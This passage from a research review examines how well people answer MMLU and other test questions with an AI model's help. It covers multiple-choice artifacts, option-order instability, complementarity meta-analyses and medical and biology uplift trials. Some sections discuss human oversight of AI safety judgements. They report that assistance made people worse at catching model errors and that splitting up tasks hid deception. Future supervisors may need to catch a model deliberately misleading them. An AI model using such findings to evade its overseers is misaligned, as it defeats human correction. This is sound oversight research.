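The tasks differ too much for a ranking, and these rates mix judgement of the model with prior knowledge. Participants in Study 1 scored 55% before they talked to the model. If they had kept their first answers, and had known as much about the questions the model got wrong as about the others, they would have matched about 55% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. This gap of about 10 points, which requires no judgement of the model, is half of the observed difference.

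Studies therefore also need people's answers from before and after they get help. Chang and colleagues used these in ChatBench to count how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The most informative cases are those in which a person's first answer differs from the model's. People defer heavily if they usually switch to the model's answer in these cases, and indiscriminately if they switch as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Steyvers and colleagues did not collect first answers, so their 82% agreement rate includes cases in which people would have chosen the same option without the model.

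Studies should also report confidence at each stage, since accuracy alone would not have shown that research strengthened people's belief in GPT-4's mistakes. Researchers need to measure both calibration and discrimination, because people who copy every answer can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On four-option questions, asking people how likely the model's answer is to be right also helps, because they can have good reason to doubt it and still have no better option to choose.

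All of these measures require enough questions that the model gets wrong. With a model that scores 93%, a participant who answers 20 MMLU questions will see one or two wrong answers. Flawed questions limit MMLU scores to about 95% to 97%, so they could account for roughly half to two-thirds of such a model's apparent mistakes. A participant who seems to have missed an error may therefore have agreed with a sound answer. Researchers can start with audited questions and deliberately include more that the model gets wrong, as Recchia and colleagues did, but participants may then learn to trust the model less than they would in ordinary use.

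## Experiments on the multiple-choice format

The answer format affects what a score measures, even when the questions are well chosen. Every MMLU question comes with four options, which participants and models can use to find answers they could not have produced on their own. People rarely have such a list outside exams. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of tasks resembled multiple choice.

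### Answering from the options alone

Someone who sees only the answer options can do no better than chance unless the options hint at the answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested this by hiding the questions in MMLU and two other tests from four open models, including Meta's LLaMA-2. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter.

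Memorised answers did not seem to explain this. The researchers also showed the models each question with the correct answer printed beside all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do better than guessing. Scores stayed close to the baseline.

Newer models also beat chance. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options of 1,000 MMLU questions. They list results for six of these models, which scored between 39% and 49% when they could reason first. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored highest. Someone who knew the answers to about a third of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would also be expected to score 49%.

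Some ways of answering from the options alone require more knowledge than others. *BenchMarker* gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question. The second method requires some of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

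In 2025, Balepur and colleagues read samples of the models' written reasoning to see how the models chose their answers. When a model guessed an MMLU question from its options, the guess matched the original question's meaning 77% of the time if the model went on to choose the right answer, and 13% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches an answer, but these results suggest that much of the success came from knowledge rather than superficial cues.

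*BenchMarker* tries to count the superficial cases. It gives three strong models the answer options without the question, and flags the question if their majority vote picks the right option but their guess at the missing question is wrong. It flagged 12% of the MMLU questions it checked and 13% of those from MMLU-Redux. Luck could explain most of these flags. If the models guessed blindly on half of the questions, they would be right on a quarter of those, or 12.5% of the total.

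A model can also learn to pick the right answer from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small open model to do this. It reached 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where blind guessing scores 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and the style of machine-written options may give them away. When models saw only the options in the 2024 experiment, they also did best on HellaSwag, the one test that combined human-written right answers with machine-written wrong ones.

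These experiments show that the options contain usable information, but not that models ignore the question when they can see it. People can use this information too. Students who know part of a subject often pick the odd one out or eliminate options that look wrong.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

According to Chandak and colleagues, Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple choice in 1916 as a faster and more objective alternative to grading essays, but later warned that tests built on it reduced learning to finding shortcuts. One reason for such doubts is that recognising an answer is usually easier than recalling it. A person who cannot name the capital of Australia may still recognise Canberra in a list.

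Models can score much higher when they are given answer options. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that normally have no options, by having GPT-4o mini write three plausible wrong answers for each. GPT-4o scored 35% without options and 73% with them. Guessing explains only part of the gain, since a model that knew 35% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would score about 51%. The other 22 points must come from recognising the right answer or eliminating wrong ones, although machine-written wrong answers may have made this easier.

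When given answer options, GPT-4o got 137 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them, about 9% of those it had originally got right. But its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.04 with options, so someone who learned from a multiple-choice test how far to trust its stated confidence would trust it too much on open questions.

Raman and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 27 models on 15 tests, including MMLU. On questions whose answers a program could grade, most large models scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to produce an answer themselves. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored 77% without options, so it could gain at most 23 points from seeing them. Working out an approximate answer and choosing the closest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options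 and wrong without them. Some of the gap may come from strict grading, since the program could mark a numerical answer wrong for having too many digits.

A model can also get different questions right in the two formats. Chandak and colleagues gave a small open model difficult mathematics problems in both formats. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the multiple-choice results had an agreement of only 0.26 with the correct grading of the model's free answers. In 85% of the cases where the two differed, the model was right with options and wrong without them.

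### Order, letters and "none of the others"

A model that knows an answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list. Early models often did not. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) found a 13-point gap between the most and least favourable orders for GPT-4, even on tasks where its accuracy exceeded 90%. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) found that reordering the options can lower a model's MMLU score.

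The problem has not disappeared, at least in smaller models. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, took 20 questions from each MMLU subject and rotated the options so that each one appeared in every position. They counted an answer as unstable if the model did not choose the same option every time:

| Model | Accuracy | Unstable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% |
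| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 55% |

Llama also did better when the correct answer was in some positions than in others. When it reasoned before answering, this bias nearly vanished, but 53% of its answers were still unstable, about as many as without reasoning. Hanna and Feng cite earlier work in which removing the answer letters reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy.

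An assisted participant could quickly check whether the model's answer is uncertain by reordering the options and asking again. Like the resets that participants used in 2022, this check would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Changing the content of the options has a much larger effect. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option in 13,346 MMLU questions with "None of the other answers", which became the right choice. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 from 66% to 9%.

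The researchers treat these drops as evidence that models rely on memory instead of reasoning. But GPT-3.5's 9% is well below chance, which shows that it avoided the new option. Other models favor similar wording. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions, reasoning models chose "No other option is correct" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Scores on such questions therefore depend partly on how a model responds to the phrase. Models can also lose points because a question is flawed. If it originally had two correct options, replacing one leaves the other, and a model that chooses the remaining one is marked wrong.

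### One question in two forms

Suppose a shop mistakenly puts a $20 price tag on a $200 coat. A customer offers $20 at the till, but the cashier refuses. Under general contract law in England or the United States, must the shop sell the coat for $20?

- A: Yes, because the tag was an offer and the customer accepted it.
- B: Yes, because the customer had already picked up the coat.
- C: No, because the tag only invited customers to make an offer.
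- D: No, because a contract of sale must be in writing.

The answer is C. A participant working with a model can paste in the whole question and copy the letter it gives. A more careful participant will notice that A and C differ on whether a price tag is an offer, and can ask the model only about that point.

A participant can also answer correctly without knowing the rule that explains why the shop was free to refuse. Someone who has heard that shops may refuse a sale can rule out A and B. D looks wrong too, because everyone buys things without a written contract, so only C is left.

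In the open form, the participant sees only the story and the question. They must decide which facts the model needs, including that the cashier refused before taking any money. Without that detail, the model may reasonably discuss what happens after a sale is complete. The model may also mention that consumer law in some places gives buyers further rights, and the participant must decide whether that matters here. They must then write an answer complete enough to earn the point, without answer options to show whether "no" alone is enough.

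The two forms differ most when the model is wrong. If the model's answer is that the tag was an offer, a participant with options can see a competing explanation in C and ask about it. In the open form, they would have to think of it themselves. On MMLU, a participant who rejects the model's answer also has only three alternatives left, so even partial knowledge can be enough to find the correct one. Options can therefore make complementarity easier to achieve than in ordinary work.

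Answer options can also create work for the participant. In the 2022 conversation about the deed, the model's first answer was another name for the correct option, but the participant needed several more messages to match the two.

Adding answer options can increase or decrease augmentation, depending on the model. Suppose people know 20% of the answers to a set of factual questions and can copy GPT-4o, which Chhikara found to score 35% without options and 73% with them. Without options, copying would raise people's score from 20% to 35%, a gain of 15 points. With options, they would score 40% alone by guessing when they don't know the answer, so copying would gain them 33 points. If a stronger model scored 90% without options and 95% with them, adding options would instead shrink the gain from 70 points to 55.

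### Why researchers keep the options

Four-option questions have practical advantages that are hard to replace. They are cheap to grade uniformly, and participants lose no points for poor spelling or unusual phrasing. The options also clarify what a question is asking. When Chandak and colleagues looked for questions that made sense without options and had a single correct answer, they had to discard more than half of their sample from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

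Multiple choice can also test reasoning. For example, the options in MMLU's percentile question are little help to someone who does not understand percentiles. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well models did without options, as long as the models finished reasoning before seeing the options. So the weakness is partly in the procedure, which researchers can change without changing the questions.

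### Repairs and their costs with human participants

The easiest fix is to show each participant the options in a random order. This evens out position effects but doesn't stop people from eliminating options. Shuffling also breaks options that refer to others, such as "all of the above". Hanna and Feng found such options in 78 of their 1,140 questions, and they were the right answer in 41 of those, so a participant who favoured them could do much better than chance on these questions. Dropping these questions would remove about 7% of the set. Researchers should also test the model alone with the options in several orders, since participants will paste them in whatever order they see.

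Adding wrong options or improving them is harder. *BenchMarker* estimates that the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and that the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but "does not change" is marked wrong. People also need longer to read ten options than four, so each participant can answer fewer questions.

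Rewriting a question by hand can remove a particular clue to its answer. One science question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without seeing the question by choosing the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, this no longer worked. Such edits require someone who knows the subject, and models cannot yet make them reliably. *BenchMarker* had three models repair questions from another test, and more than half of the rewritten questions had new errors.

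An "I don't know" option would let participants admit ignorance instead of guessing. It did little to stop models from answering MMLU questions they could not see. With the option, GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 49% to 44%, and two of the other five models scored slightly higher. People may use the option more honestly, but cautious participants would then score lower than bold ones with the same knowledge.

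Researchers could instead ask participants to mark every option they still consider possible. In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues borrowed a scoring rule for this from educational testing. An answer earns 1/n of a point if the correct option is among the n marked, and nothing otherwise. The marks would help separate people who know an answer from people who have narrowed it down to two, which the 2022 scores could not do. But the rule rewards people for hiding mild doubts. Someone who thinks one option is 70% likely to be correct and another 30% expects 0.7 points from marking only the first and 0.5 from marking both. Asking for a probability for each option avoids this if the payment rule rewards honest estimates, but participants need time to learn such a rule.

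The most thorough repair is to remove the options and have a model compare each free-form answer with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues checked this method against human graders on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models doing the matching agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The method cost no more than multiple choice, because the tested models wrote longer responses when given options. Hanna and Feng tried a simpler matcher that looked for similar text, and it lost many more points.

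A free-answer version would raise further problems in studies with people. The questions that can be converted come disproportionately from science and mathematics, so the test would no longer cover MMLU's subjects evenly. The graders also checked only answers written by models. Unaided people may type a few hurried words while assisted people paste a polished paragraph, and a matcher that favoured the paragraph would exaggerate the benefit of assistance. Researchers would need to check a sample from each condition by hand. The human graders spent more than a minute on each answer, so if 100 participants answered 20 questions each, one person would need over 33 hours to check all 2,000 answers.

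For experiments with people, a two-step design looks like the best compromise. Participants first write an answer with the model's help, then the chat closes and they choose from the options. The chosen option gives an objective score on every question, while the written answers show how well participants could do without the options. Hanna and Feng tried a similar procedure on models. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy barely changed and its share of unstable answers fell by about eight percentage points, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by about six points. The chat needs to close because a reasoning model that sees the options in the second step can still exploit them. The design only works for questions that make sense without the options. Each question also takes longer, so a study needs more participants to detect the same gain.

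## Assisted performance on other tests and tasks

Researchers who give MMLU to people working with a model usually want to learn about something besides exams. Experiments on other tests, long documents and medical advice show how well the MMLU results generalize. In most of them, as on MMLU, people with a model do better than people alone. Whether they also do better than the model alone varies a great deal by task.

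### The average of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments with 370 results. Most of the AI systems were not generative, so few of them resembled a chatbot.

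The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. If people average 70% alone and 75% with AI, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.5.

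People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a clear augmentation gain. Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone, they did worse by 0.23. That second comparison depended heavily on the task and on who was ahead:

| Results | Average g against the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
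| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The study classed a task as a decision if participants chose from a fixed set of options, and as creation if they produced something open-ended. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, gives spotting deepfakes and diagnosing patients as examples of decisions, and summarising social media posts and answering questions in a chat as examples of creation. It also says that people and AI together often did better on creative tasks than either did alone. The average gain on those tasks was positive, but it is based on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. The evidence for a difference between decision and creation tasks is stronger than the evidence for a gain on creation tasks.

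By this definition, an MMLU question is a decision, and the same question without its options is closer to creation. Removing the options might therefore change how much people can add, as well as how hard the question is. But the kind of task may not itself affect how much people can add. In the newer experiments that *AutoAnalysis* covers, AI beat people by a wide margin on decisions and performed about as well as they did on creation, so the performance gap between AI and people also differed between the two kinds of task.

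An earlier experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how much the results of working with an AI depend on how well people and the AI each do alone. Participants did two tasks using the same interface, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still lower than the AI's score alone. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, well above what either scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

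Reluctance to follow the AI's advice is a simpler mechanism that probably contributes to the pattern in the table. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. A person who always keeps their own answers matches the better of the two if they are more accurate than the AI, but falls short by the whole gap if the AI is more accurate. Any such reluctance therefore produces the pattern, even among people with no skill at judging the AI. Leading models score far above ordinary participants on MMLU, so a new MMLU experiment would fall into the less favourable case, where the AI is ahead.

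Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame part of the shortfall on how researchers ran the experiments. They went back to the 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the average g was +0.30 when participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, and −0.31 when they got explanations without feedback.

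This fits the 2022 MMLU experiment, in which participants saw the correct answer after every question and outscored the model. It fits less well with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where people still followed wrong advice when they were given feedback and payment. The +0.30 figure comes from 24 results, with an interval of −0.18 to +0.48. No study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

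### Choosing between people's answers and a model's

Two studies from 2026 used a stronger model and harder questions than most of the experiments in the meta-analysis. Xu and colleagues gathered 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, fact-finding and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered questions without a model's help. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the study used its most common answer.

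On the 952 questions in the main comparison, a majority vote of the human answers was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers by confidence reached 69.3%. That gain over the model alone is about four questions, and the researchers picked the best of several rules after seeing the results, so it could easily be luck. They estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small.

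People were right about half the time, but they were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A rule that always chose correctly between the person's answer and the model's would have scored 77.8%. The actual rules rarely identified the questions where only the person was right, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

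Xu and colleagues then tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model got right, but on questions the model got wrong it rose by only five points, which could be chance. Participants also tended to favour the suggestion they saw first.

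Another group answered smaller questions that the model had made by splitting up the original question. This seemed to help with stories, where a reader can look up one point at a time, although the comparison included only 16 story questions. It failed completely on deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

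Several of the same researchers next studied judgements that matter for AI safety. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, such as whether a planned action is dangerous or whether a model is lying. The researchers combined three people's answers to each question by vote. The vote was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model.

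The people and the model had similar scores but often got different questions right. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only the model on 15.5%, so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. People were right on 37% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 29% in the study by Xu and colleagues. People were also more useful partners for a model than a second model was, since their errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with a Gemini model's (0.60).

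None of the methods Shi and colleagues tried turned this into a reliable gain. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

Assistance made people's answers more like the model's. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini divided the questions into parts, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both falls are large, but the researchers collected data for each condition separately and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Xu and colleagues,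 who showed people two suggestions, found neither a fall nor a clear gain in accuracy on the model's mistakes.

### Where people did add something

Complementarity was much clearer in a quiz tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) put 23 experienced quiz players into teams, and each team chose two AI teammates from 16 systems. On the questions designed for collaboration, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw each AI's answer, explanation and stated confidence before giving a final answer.

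The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Someone who ignored the players and picked a correct AI answer whenever there was one would have scored 77.6%. The players' first answer or at least one of the two AI answers was right on 81.2% of the questions. The final score was slightly higher than that, so teams must sometimes have found a right answer that neither the players nor the AIs had proposed at first.

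Several features of the tournament favoured the teams. The question writers deliberately chose topics on which people and AI had different strengths, such as wordplay and cultural references. The players knew the game well, and they could compare two AI systems with each other. Teams that did not already have the right answer switched to it more often when both AIs gave it than when the AIs disagreed. Teams also learned from experience, and the share of AI disagreements in which they picked the right AI rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

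Part of the gain may have had nothing to do with AI. Teams gave their final answer after a second discussion, and no team had a second discussion without seeing the AI answers. A comparison group that did so would show how many mistakes players catch by thinking again.

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) gave 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. Participants could read the manual, ask an assistant about it or do both. The assistant retrieved the five manual passages most similar to each message and passed them to a language model, which wrote the reply. The researchers used Meta's Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

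At every model size, people with the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone when it received each question once in its original wording. People with the medium model did better than people with the small one. The difference between people with the medium and large models was not significant, but with fewer than 40 people per model and only nine questions, the study could have missed a modest difference. In ChatBench, the gap between a small model and GPT-4o narrowed in a similar way.

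This is not evidence of complementarity, because no group worked with the manual alone. Participants used the manual for about a third of their answers, so they may have beaten the assistant by finding the right page themselves. They could also reword a question when the assistant retrieved the wrong passages, while the assistant alone had one attempt.

Participants with access to the manual still made some mistakes. On a question about how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate, the assistant often gave the time for a full 360-degree circle. Turning around requires only 180 degrees, but many participants did not notice the difference and copied the answer.

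*MMLU-Reason* (Tie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested experts on 106 difficult questions that combine text and images. The experts scored 29.2% alone and 52.9% with GPT-4o, while the best model tested scored 42.5%. The assisted experts beat that model by 11 questions, a gap that could be due to chance. The paper gives no score for GPT-4o alone, which is the most important comparison for the experts who used it.

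In the quiz and flight manual tasks, people could check a model's answer against knowledge the model lacked, a second AI or the document itself. Ordinary participants in an MMLU experiment have only their memory and a chat window, so they are unlikely to notice when a leading model is wrong about an obscure fact. Low gains on MMLU may therefore reflect these limited resources more than people's general ability to check a model.

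### Medical advice from chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide what to do about their symptoms, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. The 1,298 participants, all in the United Kingdom, had to name relevant conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

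The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (made by Cohere) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the web or relied on their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

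People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they received the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants also failed to use much of what the models told them. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations but appeared in only about a third of final answers.

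Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly higher. An MMLU participant who gets several possible answers from a model can at least check which of them are among the four options.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which, like MMLU's professional medicine questions, draws on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to their users' scores, and models that scored above 80% sometimes had users who scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients scored higher than real users, as simulated users also did in ChatBench, and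 their results were only weakly related to real users' results.

People with medical training can get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a model. Students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model found the diagnosis and none of the others did. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge whether a suggested disease fits, the two steps where Bean and colleagues' participants had the most trouble. But the experiments differ in many other ways, including the cases and the scoring.

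### Novices on biology tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several models with novices who could search the web but not use a model. Across the tests, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate. But the models alone often outscored the novices who used them.

A ratio as high as 4.16 is possible only when the comparison group scores very low. The unaided participants in the 2022 MMLU experiment scored 57%, so even a perfect score would have been less than double theirs. The ratio therefore doesn't show that models help novices in biology several times as much as they help people on MMLU.

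The results for practical work are less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to models did not improve the main outcome, but few participants in either group achieved it, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. Participants who used the models more did not do better. Written questions do not test whether someone can carry out a procedure by hand, so a high assisted score on them is weak evidence that the person can.

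### What an assisted MMLU score can stand for

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. It depends on the claim as well as the test, since a spelling test may be good evidence that someone can spell but poor evidence that they can write. An assisted MMLU score is direct evidence of how well certain people answer certain exam questions with a certain model. Researchers have used, or might use, such scores to support at least three broader claims, and the evidence for each is different.

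**Comparing interfaces.** To test whether a chatbot is more useful when it asks a clarifying question before answering, researchers could randomly assign people to a version that does so or to one that answers at once, with the same model and MMLU questions for both groups. Of the three uses, this one depends least on the quality of the test, because flawed questions and memorised answers affect both groups and are unlikely to create a large difference between them.

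The result may still not carry over to other tasks. If participants can paste in the whole question, the chatbot has nothing to clarify and the feature will look useless, even though it might have helped the people in the medical study who left out symptoms. An interface can even raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another. In the study by Shi and colleagues, showing people three candidate answers raised their accuracy by over 30 points on questions about bias and fairness but lowered it by 26 points on a fact-finding test. The model that suggested the answers could not search the web, which probably contributed to the drop. Showing that one interface is better in general therefore requires more than one kind of test.

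Overall accuracy can rise even as people get worse at noticing a model's mistakes, so on its own it can't show that oversight works. When Gemini divided questions into parts, people's overall accuracy rose by two points, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell by 14 points.

Separate results for the model's mistakes would reveal such a fall, but a model's mistakes on an exam mostly come from gaps in its knowledge. The supervisors of a future system may also have to catch a model that is trying to mislead them. Success on MMLU would be some evidence that people can catch honest mistakes, but very little that they can catch deception. In work on deception, Xu and colleagues found that dividing up the task hid what people were supposed to look for.

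The medical study is the closest available check on whether assisted exam scores predict how much models help people at work, and its result is discouraging. But it compared users' results with the exam scores of models alone. People's assisted exam scores might predict more, because they reflect some of the trouble people have in explaining a problem and judging the reply. The comparison also had only 30 pairs of scores for each outcome, from three models and ten scenarios, so it could have missed a modest relationship.

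Assisted MMLU scores may not strongly predict how well people do with a model's help on other tasks. In ChatBench, a model's own accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how well people answered it with the model's help, and changing the task adds further differences. Researchers could test the relationship directly by giving the same people MMLU questions and realistic tasks from their own work, with the same model for both. If the people who gained most on the exam also gained most on the work tasks, an assisted MMLU score would help predict who benefits. Researchers would need to repeat the study with several models to learn whether the score also predicts which model helps most.

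### Other tests for assisted people

A test for assisted people needs room for improvement, a reliable key and a cost that allows enough participants. Each alternative to MMLU gives up something:

| Test | Room for improvement | Quality of the key | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited MMLU questions | Little with leading models, more with small ones | Good, though the audit may have missed some flaws | About 50 cents per answer in ChatBench |
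| Humanity's Last Exam | Large, but ordinary people can rarely use it | Specialised, so hard for others to check | High if specialists take part |
| QuALITY (questions on long stories) | GPT-5-mini missed 19% | Readers can check answers in the story | Reading about 5,000 words |
| Quiz questions for people and AI | Large by design | Judges agreed on more than 95% of answers | $5 to write each question, plus editing |
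| Questions on a flight manual | Large for small models | Two graders agreed closely (kappa of 0.90) | About £1.40 per answer |
| Safety judgements | Sonnet missed 35% | At least 90% of labels correct | $15 an hour, with three people per question |
| Medical scenarios | Large for people with a model | Three doctors agreed on the course of action | Seven doctors to prepare ten scenarios |

(The costs per answer divide what researchers paid participants by the number of questions, and leave out staff time and recruitment fees.)

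A test on which the model scores low can show what people add only if they can correct some of the model's errors. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored 19% on Humanity's Last Exam. Individual participants scored under 10%, and even the best rule for choosing between their unassisted answers and the model's did not improve on the model's score. The strongest models now score far higher on a refined version of the exam, so ordinary people would find it even harder to correct them. The same questions could be a good test for specialists, but a study would need a different group for almost every subject.

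Tests with a source document avoid this problem because someone who knows nothing about the subject can still check a claim against the document. The answer key is also easier to defend because anyone can compare it with the text. But these tests take a lot of time, with participants averaging 25 minutes to answer nine questions about the flight manual. The researchers also had to exclude eight people who admitted using outside tools.

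Strict selection standards rule out most tests. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty tests and required labels that were at least 90% accurate and a score below 70% for the model they used in screening. They most often rejected tests because models already did too well. An estimated 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed, so it could meet the accuracy standard, but leading models score nearly 20 points or more above the 70% limit.

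If an answer key is 90% accurate and a model scores 65%, up to 10 of the model's 35 apparent mistakes per 100 questions may be errors in the key. On MMLU, with a model that scores 93%, flawed questions could account for half or more of the apparent mistakes. Using harder questions or a smaller model lowers the score, so the same error rate in the key accounts for a smaller share of the apparent mistakes.

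Less rigid answer formats can cause scoring errors that are easy to overlook. In one dataset, Shi and colleagues asked people to mark each of four statements as true or false. Their program at first accepted only one way of typing the answer. It discarded 26% of the unassisted answers but less than 0.1% of the answers from people who worked through Gemini's smaller questions, because that interface controlled what they could type. This error produced most of the apparent benefit of assistance on that dataset. On an MMLU question, both groups would have clicked one of four options.
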